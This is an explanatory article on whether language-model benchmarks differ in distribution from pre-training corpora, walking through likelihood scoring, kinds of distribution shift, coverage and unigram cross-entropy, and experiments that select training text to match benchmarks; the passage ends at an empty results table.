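# Are language-model benchmarks out of distribution for the data models are trained on?

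## What does it mean for a benchmark to be out of distribution?

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next token is, given the text before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words. Developers train the model on a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, called the pre-training corpus. They adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get a higher probability. The result, before any training to follow instructions or any reinforcement learning, is a base model. To find out what it can do, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the percentage it gets right. The test is zero-shot when the model sees no worked examples before the question.

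People often take a good zero-shot score as a sign that a model generalizes beyond its training material. This assumes that the benchmark's questions are out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different probability distribution than the training text. Whether they do depends on which features of the text the distribution describes. A text has words, word order, a topic and factual content, and a benchmark can resemble the training corpus in one of these but not another.

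### The corpora and the benchmarks

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested this question directly in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They trained small base models (400 million to 3.36 billion parameters) from scratch on four public corpora, so they knew what text each model had learned from. C4 is a cleaned-up web crawl from 2019. OpenWebText publicly re-creates the training data of OpenAI's GPT-2, which consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It has about 9 billion tokens, by far the fewest of the four. The newer DCLM and FineWeb-Edu both start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and keep the pages that an automatic classifier rates highly, for general quality in DCLM and for educational value in FineWeb-Edu.

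The benchmarks are all in English, and most are multiple choice.

| Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|
| ARC (Easy and Challenge) | School science questions |
| SciQ | Science questions written by crowd workers |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science questions that need a scientific fact plus everyday knowledge |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, law and medicine among them |
| PIQA | Choosing the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task |
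| SWAG | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a described scene |
| HellaSwag | The successor to SWAG, with more deceptive wrong endings |
| SocialIQA | Questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations |
| LAMBADA | Supplying the last word of a passage, which takes the wider context to guess |

Some of the experiments add CommonsenseQA, on everyday knowledge, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

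### How likelihood scoring picks an answer

A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. Evaluators therefore append each option to the question in turn, compute the probability the model assigns to that continuation, and take the most probable option as the model's choice, rather than having the model write an answer. Kim and colleagues note that the widely used lm-evaluation-harness software handles zero-shot multiple choice this way.

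The item and probabilities in this example are invented. The question is "Which of these will a magnet pick up?" and there are four options. For simplicity, each word is one token. The model assigns a probability to the first word of an option given the question, then to the second word given the question and the first word, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole option.

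| Option | First word | Second word | Third word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wooden spoon | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| an iron nail | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| a glass marble | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| a rubber band | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.6 | 0.0024 |

The iron nail gets the highest likelihood, so the model's answer is marked correct. The rubber band comes second largely because "band" so often follows "rubber", which has nothing to do with magnets. Likelihood scores reflect both knowledge about the world and habits of phrasing, and the final percentage does not separate them.

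Longer options also tend to score lower, because each added word multiplies the product by another factor below one. Suppose the right option read "an iron nail lying on the workbench". If the four extra words had probabilities of, for example, 0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, the product would fall to 0.0000015, and the rubber band would score higher. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the negative logarithm of the product by the length of the option. The nail then comes to about 0.55 bits per character and the rubber band to 0.67. Lower is better, so the nail ranks first again. In their experiments on selecting training text, Kim and colleagues use a length-normalized score of this type for ARC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and PIQA, and plain accuracy for the other tasks.

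LAMBADA has no answer options to compare, so evaluators either check whether the model predicts the right last word or report its perplexity. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigns higher probability to the true text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

The match between corpus and benchmark matters because training fits the model's probabilities to the corpus, and the scoring compares those same probabilities. If a benchmark uses the words and phrases of the corpus, some of the model's score may come from that similarity.

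### Four senses of the term

In the narrowest use, a question is out of distribution if that exact question never occurs in the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines train-test overlap as the extent to which test data appears in the training data. Zero overlap rules out simple copying, or contamination, but it doesn't show that the test comes from a different distribution, because two samples from one distribution can easily have no item in common. For example, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of how to train small models with the help of larger ones, holds back part of FineWeb-Edu from training and uses it as the in-domain test, so the test text is unseen but still in distribution.

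The term can also refer to word frequencies. A text collection's word distribution is the relative frequency of each word, ignoring order. A school science quiz uses "friction" and "photosynthesis" far more often than the web as a whole, so its word distribution differs from a general crawl's even if the crawl contains every word in the quiz. Kim and colleagues measure this difference but note that it leaves out syntax, the way words combine, and which facts occur together.

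In a broader sense, a passage is out of distribution if its text as a whole, including word order, style and subject, is unlikely to have come from the process that generated the corpus. Nobody can calculate that probability, so researchers commonly use a trained model's perplexity instead. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* counts eleven other collections as out of distribution for the models it trains on FineWeb-Edu. They include programming problems, court cases and mathematics exercises, but also C4, which like FineWeb-Edu is a filtered crawl of the English-language web. The label therefore covers changes as large as prose to computer code and as small as one web crawl to another.

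Finally, the correct answer to a question on the benchmark may differ from the answer that usually follows it in the training data. In a corpus of American cookery writing, for example, the answer to "At what temperature does water boil?" would nearly always be 212. On a science quiz that asked the question in the same words, the correct answer would be 100.

A test can be in distribution in one of these senses and out of distribution in another. Suppose the corpus is the sentence "The dog bit the postman", repeated many times, and the test is "The postman bit the dog". The two have identical word distributions, including capitals, so any measure based only on word counts gives a difference of zero. But the test sentence never appears in the corpus. With capitals kept, only one of its four pairs of neighbouring words, "bit the", appears there, so a model that had learned the corpus well would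 assign the sentence a very low probability. The correct answer to "Who was bitten?" also changes from the postman to the dog.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Statisticians have a standard way to split such differences. Write x for the input, here the question, and y for the correct output. The joint distribution factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each question appears, and p(y | x) describes which answer goes with a given question. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes between training and test while p(y | x) stays the same. Under conditional shift, p(y | x) changes, as in the boiling-water case. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of the field, adds "full shift" for cases where both change, and notes that full shifts may occur in language modelling, where a change in the text directly changes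 what should come next.

Sources use the term "label shift" differently, which causes confusion. The taxonomy uses it for a change in p(y | x). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls that change "concept shift" and uses "label shift" for a change in how common each answer is. Calling a change in p(y | x) "conditional shift" avoids the confusion.

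Conditional shift is common in ordinary language. The taxonomy's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, mentions words that once signalled dislike and later became approving slang. Prompting can remove some of these conflicts. If the input states that the review is about mascara, the two cases become different inputs x, each with its own answer, and the conditional shift becomes a covariate shift or no shift.

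Whether a shift is covariate or conditional depends on what counts as the input. In the example of the dog and the postman, if x is the full sentence, the test input is new but the rule is unchanged (whoever gets bitten needs the bandage), which is covariate shift. If x is only the word counts, the input is the same but the answer has flipped. This is conditional shift, and a measure that uses only word counts cannot detect it.

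A classical result shows why the two parts need separate treatment. Zhao sets out a bound by Ben-David and colleagues for problems with two possible answers:

test error ≤ training-domain error + ½ d + λ*

The term d measures how much the two sets of inputs differ, judged by where the classifiers under consideration disagree with one another. The term λ* is the smallest combined error that any single one of those classifiers achieves over both domains. Making the inputs more alike shrinks d but can leave λ* unchanged. If training and test data follow different labeling rules, no single classifier does well on both, even if the inputs match perfectly. The bound is only an upper limit on error, so a large d does not prove that a model will fail.

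### Rare text and text outside the support

A distribution's support is roughly the set of things it can produce, and its density measures how likely each of them is. A benchmark item may lie in a low-density region of the training distribution, where examples are few, or outside the support, where there are none, and these cases pose different problems for a learner.

Zhao proves that the second problem has no solution without further assumptions. Suppose a set of inputs has probability zero in training and positive probability in the test, and consider two worlds where the correct answers are opposite on this set and the same on every other input. The training data look the same in both worlds, so any learning method that uses only those data must produce the same predictor in both, and that predictor will be wrong on the set in at least one of them. To do well on the set, a learner needs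 an assumption that connects it to the training inputs, such as that the same rule holds for both. When text is rare in training but not absent, the data contain some evidence about it, and more data will usually add more.

For language, it is hard to draw the line between what is inside and outside a distribution's support. Language models usually give every token in their vocabulary a probability above zero, so no sequence is impossible for them, although, as Zhao remarks, the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. For example, a sentence of 20 words that averages 8 bits per word has a probability of 2 to the power of −160, or about one in 10 to the power of 48. No corpus is big enough to make such a sentence likely to appear in it. Most long sentences that people write, including ordinary ones, are missing from the corpus, so a sentence's absence is almost no evidence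 that it lies outside the corpus's support.

Researchers have to construct a test to make it clearly out of distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model letter by letter on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4. It then adds typing errors to a chosen share of the words in the test stories, with one error per affected word and no change in word length. These errors are out of distribution because the training data should contain essentially none. They also cannot change how the text divides into tokens, because the model works on letters. The researchers can control the size of the shift by changing the share of words with errors.

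### Why the classical picture fits web-scale corpora badly

Zhang and colleagues recall that before web-scale training, the designer of an evaluation generally specified both the training set and the test set. A researcher could train an image model on photographs, test it on sketches, and be confident that sketches were a new domain. But web-scale image collections also contain sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes an attempt to restore the old test by reducing LAION, a huge set of images from the web, to a subset containing only natural photographs. Experiments with CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions, showed that a significant portion of what had looked like generalization to new styles came from examples of those styles in its training data.

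Text models have the same difficulty, and secrecy makes it worse. Developers now choose the training data and often keep it private, while other people write the tests. When Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers in 2024, they found open training data for four and published figures on the overlap between training and test data, with a method, for another five. For the other 21, outsiders could not compare the training data with the tests. In such cases, researchers tend to assume, without checking, that the two differ, which the 2022 taxonomy calls "assumed shift". Some tasks in BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark meant in part to measure generalization, fall into this category because the models' training data were not public.

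Recent papers define "out of distribution" in different ways. A 2025 survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describes it as data that "differs statistically" from the training distribution. Taken literally, that fits almost any two collections of text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) starts from a similarly broad idea, test inputs that differ from the training data, but tests differences in task, length and format separately.

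*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit recent definition, which is relative to a stage of training. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, either because its density falls below some threshold or because it lies outside an estimate of the support. A coding request in an odd format may be in distribution for pre-training but out of distribution for the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. A base model has only one stage, so the definition is simpler to apply. The definition doesn't set the threshold, and using it requires a representative sample of the training data, which is not public for many commercial models.

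Zhao treats a benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, some of which may be in distribution for a model while others are not. On this view, scoring the magnet question by likelihood and having a person grade a chatbot's written answer to it are two different evaluations.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) consider it intractable to measure out-of-distribution reasoning robustly on standard natural-language tasks, because the training distributions are uncertain, it is unclear how to measure an item's distance from them, and most tasks can be broken into steps in exponentially many ways. They use artificial logic circuits instead. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) similarly uses programming problems in deliberately obscure languages, with results in mainstream languages as the in-distribution reference.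 There are much firmer grounds for calling the material in these tests unfamiliar, but the tests cannot show whether ARC or HellaSwag is unfamiliar too.

Checking whether a benchmark is out of distribution requires access to both the benchmark and the training corpus, so that the two can be compared. Kim and colleagues compare them using word counts. Chung and Kim titled the first version of the study, from February 2026, *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*. Their evidence for that conclusion is based on word frequencies, which ignore word order, so "the dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" would count as a perfect match.

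## How is the overlap in words between a benchmark and a corpus measured?

Researchers measure the overlap using two lists of word counts, one for the benchmark and one for the corpus. One measure is coverage, the share of the benchmark's words that appear in the corpus. Unigram cross-entropy (UCE), the main measure in the study by Kim and colleagues, also depends on how often each word appears. A unigram is a single word taken without its neighbours.

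### Splitting the text and counting the words

Counting words requires a rule for what a word is. Kim and colleagues first apply NFKC normalization, a Unicode procedure that replaces variant characters with ordinary ones, so that "CO₂" becomes "CO2". They then remove punctuation and split the text at every space. They keep capital letters, so "Energy" at the start of a sentence and "energy" elsewhere count as different words.

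They could have counted tokens instead, since those are the units the model works with. But token counts depend on how a particular tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides each word. If a tokenizer cut "photosynthesis" into "photos" and "ynthesis", web pages about holiday photos would raise the count of half a biology term. A comparison based on tokens therefore mixes effects of the tokenizer with real differences between the texts. In the February version of the study, Chung and Kim add that words and tokens are closer than they may seem, because most modern tokenizers first cut text at spaces, and the larger their vocabularies, the more of their tokens are whole words.

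The benchmark's word list covers the full text of each item's passage (if it has one), question and answer options, but leaves out the field that records which option is correct. In the magnet question, the wrong answer, "a glass marble", therefore counts as much as the right one, "an iron nail".

For the experiments on selecting training text, Kim and colleagues counted words in all the published parts of each dataset, including the test questions. When they rebuilt the word distribution from the training parts alone and measured the selected texts again, no UCE value changed by more than 0.013 bits. The training and test parts of these datasets use words in nearly the same proportions, so it matters little which part is counted.

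Dividing each count by the total turns a list into a word distribution. By convention, Q is the benchmark's distribution and P the corpus's.

### Type coverage and occurrence coverage

Coverage has two forms, which can give quite different percentages for the same texts. Type coverage is the share of the benchmark's distinct words that appear at least once in the corpus. *Using Similarity Measures to Select Pretraining Data for NER* (2019), on choosing training text for programs that find names in a document, defines it under the name "Target Vocabulary Covered":

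type coverage = |V(corpus) ∩ V(benchmark)| / |V(benchmark)|

Here V is the set of distinct words in a collection, and the bars stand for the number of words in a set. A variant counts only nouns, verbs and adjectives, leaving out words like "the" and "of", which any English corpus contains.

Occurrence coverage is the share of the benchmark's words that appear in the corpus, counting every repetition. *PreCo* (2018), a dataset for training programs to work out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, reports the complement, the out-of-vocabulary rate. This is the share of words in the test text, again counting repetitions, that are missing from the training vocabulary.

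A benchmark consisting only of "the cell makes energy and the cell stores energy" has nine words, six of them distinct. If the corpus contains all of them except "stores", type coverage is five out of six, or 83%, and occurrence coverage is eight out of nine, or 89%. In a real benchmark, the two measures differ more in how they treat rare words, because "the" may occur 10,000 times and a chemist's surname once. Type coverage gives both words equal weight.

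Kim and colleagues report coverage of about 99.9% in a column headed "Seen". The caption calls this vocabulary coverage, but the counts next to the percentages show that it is occurrence coverage, which counts a word every time it appears. The count for HellaSwag and DCLM is 8,340,904, far too many for the distinct words of an English benchmark. Across ten benchmarks and 60-billion-token samples of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, the lowest value is 99.86%, for LAMBADA and FineWeb-Edu.

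Type coverage, the share of distinct benchmark words that appear in the corpus, is lower. Kim and colleagues found 94 to 96% of these words in a 5% sample of a corpus. The whole corpus must contain at least as many, since it includes the sample. Still, the introduction's statement that the benchmark vocabulary is "fully covered" describes the running words better than the distinct ones.

### Why coverage cannot separate large corpora

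Coverage only requires a word to occur once, so a very large corpus covers nearly every word. Suppose one in every ten billion words on the web is a certain technical term. A corpus of 60 billion words would contain it six times on average. If occurrences were independent, the chance that the corpus lacked the term would be e to the power of −6, or about 0.25%. Real occurrences cluster in a few documents, so the true chance is somewhat higher. Another corpus of the same size might contain the term 6,000 times. Both corpora cover the term, but a model trained on the second would have a thousand times as many examples of it.

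In the published counts, coverage is already so high that changing the corpus or adding text makes little difference. DCLM contains 179,337 of the running words in ARC-Easy, eight more than FineWeb-Edu. C4 covers 99.85% of SciQ's running words with a sample of 8.5 billion tokens and 99.91% with 60 billion.

Kim and colleagues therefore also rank the words of each corpus from most to least common. The frequent group is the top-ranked words that together make up about 80% of the corpus's running text, and the tail is the lowest-ranked words that make up the last 5%. The next table shows how much of each benchmark's running text falls into each group, for the 60-billion-token samples. The remaining covered words rank between the two groups.

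| Benchmark | Corpus | In the frequent group | In the tail | Covered in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | FineWeb-Edu | 83.97% | 1.84% | 99.99% |
| | DCLM | 78.54% | 2.75% | 99.99% |
| | C4 | 77.74% | 3.35% | 99.98% |
| SciQ | FineWeb-Edu | 80.28% | 4.22% | 99.97% |
| | DCLM | 74.95% | 5.83% | 99.96% |
| | C4 | 73.69% | 6.93% | 99.91% |
| HellaSwag | FineWeb-Edu | 82.70% | 3.64% | 99.95% |
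| | DCLM | 82.74% | 3.06% | 99.96% |
| | C4 | 83.68% | 2.96% | 99.95% |
| PIQA | FineWeb-Edu | 74.89% | 4.42% | 99.98% |
| | DCLM | 75.43% | 3.32% | 99.99% |
| | C4 | 77.37% | 2.73% | 99.98% |

The tail column varies, but the last column hardly does. The share of ARC-Easy in the tail is almost twice as large for C4 as for FineWeb-Edu. For PIQA, which covers practical household tasks, the order is reversed, and FineWeb-Edu has the largest share in the tail. Comparing only the frequent group can also hide a difference. On HellaSwag, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM have nearly equal shares in the frequent group, at 82.70% and 82.74%, but FineWeb-Edu has a larger share in the tail.

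If a benchmark used each word as often as the corpus does, about 5% of its running text would be in the corpus's tail. ARC-Easy has less than 2% of its text in the tail of FineWeb-Edu. It therefore uses FineWeb-Edu's rare words less often than FineWeb-Edu does, as one might expect of science questions written for schoolchildren.

*PreCo* had already described a similar extension of coverage, in which low-frequency words are removed from the training vocabulary before the out-of-vocabulary rate is computed. In that dataset, the adjusted rates showed the same pattern as the plain rate, which was simpler to report. With web-scale corpora, the plain rate is close to zero everywhere, and only the adjusted rates still vary.

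A model's parameters change slightly each time a word appears in training. Chung and Kim argue in the February version that frequent words receive many such updates and are learned quickly, while rare words remain poorly estimated. Two corpora could match a benchmark equally well on average and still differ in how well a model trained on each would learn the benchmark's rare words. The split into groups can reveal this difference, though its cut-offs at 80% and 95% are arbitrary and it treats all words within a group alike.

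### Giving unseen words a probability

UCE uses the frequency of every word, including words that the corpus lacks. It takes the logarithm of each word's probability in the corpus, and a missing word has probability zero, so a single unseen surname would make the whole measure infinite.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which means giving unseen words a small probability. Kim and colleagues treat each of them as if it had occurred once. In the algorithm for their selection experiments, the probability of a benchmark word w is

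P(w) = max(c(w), 1) / (C + B)

where c(w) is the number of times the word occurs in the corpus, C is the sum of these counts over the benchmark's vocabulary, and B is the number of distinct benchmark words that the corpus lacks. Adding B to the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one again. If the corpus contains "energy" 250 times, "cell" 250 times and "the" 500 times, and the benchmark also has the word "ribosome", which the corpus lacks, then C is 1,000 and B is 1. "Ribosome" gets a probability of 1/1,001 and "energy" drops from 250/1,000 to 250/1,001.

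The total C counts only corpus words that also occur in the benchmark, so P is the distribution of the benchmark's vocabulary within the corpus. Adding a billion pages of Russian to the corpus would barely change its match with an English benchmark, even though English would become a smaller share of the training data. If C counted every word in the corpus, and half of them were Russian, each English word would have half the probability.

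### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The formula for UCE comes from the theory of data compression. Suppose a text is encoded word by word as a string of zeros and ones. The string will be shortest if common words get short codes and rare words get long ones. The ideal code length for a word with probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and three bits for 1/8. Lengths can be fractions because only the average over a long text matters.

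If the code fits the benchmark's own word frequencies, the average length per word is the entropy of the benchmark:

H(Q) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ Q(w)

The sum runs over all distinct words in the benchmark. The entropy is high when a text uses many different words and low when it repeats a few.

Now suppose that the code fits the corpus instead, and someone uses it to store the benchmark. Each word w still occurs with frequency Q(w), but its code has the length −log₂ P(w). The average is the cross-entropy, which for single words is the UCE:

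UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

The corpus's code wastes bits if the corpus uses words in different proportions. It has long codes for words that are common in the benchmark but rare in the corpus. The average waste per word is the KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) / P(w)]

To see that the three quantities fit together, write log₂ P(w) as log₂ Q(w) − log₂ [Q(w)/P(w)] and put this into the formula for UCE:

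UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ Q(w) + Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w)/P(w)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

The KL divergence is never negative. The proof needs only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = P(w)/Q(w) and summing over the vocabulary gives

Σ Q(w) ln [P(w)/Q(w)] ≤ Σ [P(w) − Q(w)] = 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is the negative KL divergence, up to a constant factor from the change of logarithm base. It is zero only if P(w) equals Q(w) for every word. The UCE is therefore never below the benchmark's entropy, and equals it only if the corpus uses words in exactly the same proportions as the benchmark.

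### A worked example

A hypothetical benchmark has three distinct words. Half of its word occurrences are "energy", a quarter are "cell" and a quarter are "the". Two corpora contain all three words, in different proportions.

| Word | Benchmark | Corpus A | Corpus B | Code length, A | Code length, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| energy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| cell | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
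| the | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 bit | 0.415 bits |

Type coverage and occurrence coverage are 100% for both corpora, so coverage cannot tell them apart. The entropy of the benchmark is

H(Q) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

and the cross-entropies are

UCE with corpus A = 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits

UCE with corpus B = 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.415 ≈ 2.35 bits

Subtracting the entropy leaves a KL divergence of 0.25 bits for corpus A and about 0.85 bits for corpus B. With corpus B, the three-bit code for "energy" adds more to the average code length than the very short code for "the" removes, because "energy" makes up half the benchmark and "the" only a quarter.

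The entropy is 1.5 bits in both results because it depends only on the benchmark. So for a fixed benchmark, any difference in UCE between two corpora is a difference in KL divergence. Kim and colleagues mostly use UCE to compare corpora in this way. Measuring the divergence itself for a real benchmark requires subtracting the entropy from the UCE.

UCE is much less useful for comparing one benchmark with another, because each has its own entropy. Chung and Kim warn in the February version that short benchmarks also give noisier estimates, which depend more on a few rare words. UCE does not track difficulty either. ARC-Challenge contains harder questions than ARC-Easy, but its UCE with FineWeb-Edu is slightly lower, at 11.08 bits against 11.19.

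### Why the direction matters

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits per word needed to store the benchmark with a code made for the corpus. KL(P‖Q) swaps the two roles, and without smoothing it is infinite for every web corpus, because each contains words that the benchmark lacks. KL(Q‖P) also suits the purpose better, because a model is trained on the corpus and then tested on the benchmark.

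Researchers who want a symmetric measure often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They average the two distributions, compute the KL divergence of each from this average, and take the mean of the two results. In bits, the result lies between 0 and 1, even if the two texts have no words in common. *Cost-effective Selection of Pretraining Data* (2020), on choosing text to train a model for social media, uses both this divergence and type coverage to compare possible training texts with the text of the final task. It computes the divergence over sequences of one to three words, and the coverage over nouns, verbs and adjectives only. Kim and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the four corpora with one another, where neither corpus in a pair is naturally the training text or the test.

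### How much the choices matter

Another researcher might have split the words or handled unseen words differently, so it helps to know how much these choices change the result.

Unseen words have little effect on the UCE. Kim and colleagues calculate that they add between 0.0095 and 0.0151 bits, whereas the UCE of ARC-Easy is 0.35 bits lower with FineWeb-Edu than with DCLM. The effect is small because unseen words are rare. As a rough estimate, if the benchmark's words occur a billion times in total in a corpus, a word with a count of one has a code of about 30 bits, nearly three times the average of around 11. But if only five in 10,000 running words are unseen, together they add 0.0005 × 30, or 0.015 bits.

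Capital letters have a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues changed all text to lower case, UCE fell by about 0.32 bits. Some drop is inevitable because merging "The" and "the" into one word adds their probabilities in the corpus, which gives the merged word a shorter code than either had before. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the texts match better.

Suppose that in the three-word example, half of the occurrences of "the" are capitalized in the benchmark and in both corpora. If capitals are kept, "The" and "the" each have a frequency of 0.125 in the benchmark and 0.25 in corpus A, so each needs a two-bit code, and the UCE with corpus A is 2 bits. Changing everything to lower case brings it back to 1.75 bits, because the entropy of the benchmark falls from 1.75 to 1.5 bits while the KL divergence stays at 0.25 bits. The UCE with corpus B also falls by 0.25 bits, so the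 difference between the two corpora is unchanged.

Capitals are not spread so evenly in real texts, and there the KL divergence can fall too. But the gap between the corpora remained after the change to lower case and in the check on smoothing. A UCE of 11.19 bits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules for splitting the text, but the differences between corpora are less sensitive to those rules.

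The choice of sample matters even less. Kim and colleagues drew five random samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. For ARC-Easy and PIQA, the standard deviation of the UCE across samples from the same corpus was at most 0.01 bits. Larger samples gave nearly the same values. For ARC-Easy and FineWeb-Edu, the UCE was 11.192 bits with 8.5 billion tokens and 11.195 with 60 billion. This is expected because the UCE depends on the relative frequencies of words, which change little once a sample is large enough, even though the number of distinct words keeps growing.

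Some corpora have such similar UCEs that small errors could change their order. In the 60-billion-token samples, the UCE of HellaSwag is 11.038 bits with C4 and 11.059 with DCLM, a difference of 0.021 bits. Sampling error seems unlikely to explain this order, since all five smaller samples of C4 gave a lower value than any of the five from DCLM. But the difference is not much larger than the total contribution of unseen words, so it is less reliable than the 0.35-bit difference on ARC-Easy.

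The February and November versions of the study describe different rules for cleaning the text and for smoothing, yet they print the same results for each task. For ARC-Easy and FineWeb-Edu, for example, both give a UCE of 11.1946 bits and 179,329 covered words. Different rules would normally change at least the last decimals, so one of the two descriptions probably doesn't match the program that produced the numbers. The checks on lower case and smoothing suggest that the comparison between corpora would hold under either set of rules, but anyone trying to reproduce the exact values would need to know which description is right.

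### Languages written without spaces

Cutting text at spaces works reasonably well for English but fails for Chinese and Japanese, which normally put no spaces between words. A program that cuts only at spaces treats the Chinese sentence 科学很有趣 ("science is interesting") as one word. Even if a corpus contained thousands of articles about 科学 ("science"), the program would find no match unless the same unbroken string appeared in it. Measured coverage is then low because it depends on whole clauses recurring, and most do not.

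The error affects UCE in the same way, since very rare strings get very long codes. Kim and colleagues compared DCLM, a corpus of mostly English text, with the non-English parts of Global-PIQA, a multilingual set of questions like those in PIQA. The UCE was 19.8 bits for French, 20.9 for Spanish, 22.5 for German, 27.2 for Chinese and 28.8 for Arabic. All are far above the 11.5 bits for the English PIQA, as expected with a mostly English corpus. But the Chinese value reflects both the scarcity of Chinese text in DCLM and the failure to find word boundaries, and we can't tell from the value alone how much each contributes. Arabic has an even higher value although it uses spaces, so a high UCE doesn't prove that the splitting went wrong.

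One solution is to run a program that finds the word boundaries before counting. The result then depends partly on the program, because there is often more than one reasonable way to divide a Chinese sentence. Another solution is to count short sequences of characters, so that 科学 counts wherever it appears. *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022) compares texts by the frequencies of 5,000 common features, which can be either words or character sequences. It tested whether such measures could identify a text's register, or type of writing, such as social media posts or encyclopedia articles. With samples of 25,000 words, accuracy was at least 95% in every language, even when the list of features came from registers that were not in the test. Character sequences could therefore extend the comparison to Chinese and Japanese benchmarks, but the results would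 be in bits per character sequence and could not be compared with the English values, which are in bits per word.

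## Does selecting training text to match a benchmark raise its score?

Kim and colleagues trained models of the same size on different corpora and compared their scores. On most benchmarks, models scored higher when their corpus had a lower UCE with the benchmark. Comparing whole corpora cannot show that the similar words cause the higher scores, because corpora also differ in many other ways. Scientific words are common in FineWeb-Edu because many of its pages explain science. Training on it exposes a model more often to both the word "photosynthesis" and correct statements about it, and either could help on a science quiz. C4 also differs from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu in age and filtering.

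An experiment can avoid these differences by changing the match within one corpus. Kim and colleagues selected documents from DCLM, and separately from FineWeb-Edu, to lower the UCE for a chosen set of benchmarks. They trained some models from scratch on the selected text and others on the same amount of randomly drawn text. The selection raised average accuracy on the chosen benchmarks by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points (pp) and changed the average on other benchmarks by less than 1 pp. Matching training text to a benchmark therefore raises a model's score on it, but further experiments suggest that word frequencies are only part of the reason.

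### How the UCE-filter works

The selection method, the UCE-filter, needs a target word distribution. In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues built it by pooling the words of seven benchmarks, the targeted tasks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, SciQ, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SWAG. Because the largest datasets contribute the most words, HellaSwag makes up 50.6% of the pool and SWAG 33.8%, while ARC-Easy makes up only 1.1%. The words of the four untargeted tasks, LAMBADA, CommonsenseQA, BoolQ and SocialIQA, were not used in the selection.

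The filter works in three steps:

1. Count how often each benchmark word occurs in the whole corpus, and compute the UCE.
2. For each document, subtract its words from the counts and compute the UCE again. The document's score is the UCE without it minus the UCE with it.
3. Rank the documents by score and keep the top 20%.

A positive score means that the UCE would rise without the document, so the document brings the corpus closer to the benchmarks. In corpus A from the three-word example, "energy" occurs 250 times, "cell" 250 times and "the" 500 times, and the UCE is 1.75 bits. If a page in this corpus about metabolism contains "energy" ten times and the other two words five times each, removing it leaves counts of 240, 245 and 495 and raises the UCE to 1.761 bits. The page scores +0.011 and ranks high. A film review that contains "the" 20 times and neither of the other words scores −0.014,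 because removing it would lower the UCE to 1.736 bits. The review's other words do not occur in the benchmark, so they have no effect.

Removing a document changes only the counts of its own words and the total, so the program needs just two passes through the 630 million documents in the DCLM source. But each score assumes that all the other documents stay. If thousands of film reviews overuse "the", removing the first few hundred may correct the excess, but the filter removes the rest too. So although the selected 20% has a lower UCE than the full corpus, it may not have the lowest possible.

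From DCLM, the filter kept about 126 million documents with 227 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues trained each model on 70 billion tokens from this pool. For comparison, they trained other models on 70 billion tokens from the same number of randomly chosen documents.

### Accuracy on targeted and untargeted tasks

Any method that favours benchmark-like text might beat random text, so Kim and colleagues also tested an older method, DSIR (data selection with importance resampling), with the same seven targets. DSIR counts the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in a document. For each one, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the benchmarks to its frequency in the corpus, then adds up these logarithms over the document. Documents with higher totals are more likely to be selected.

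The next table gives the results for 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on text from DCLM. Each accuracy is an average over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Selection | UCE, targeted tasks | Accuracy, targeted tasks | Accuracy, untargeted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
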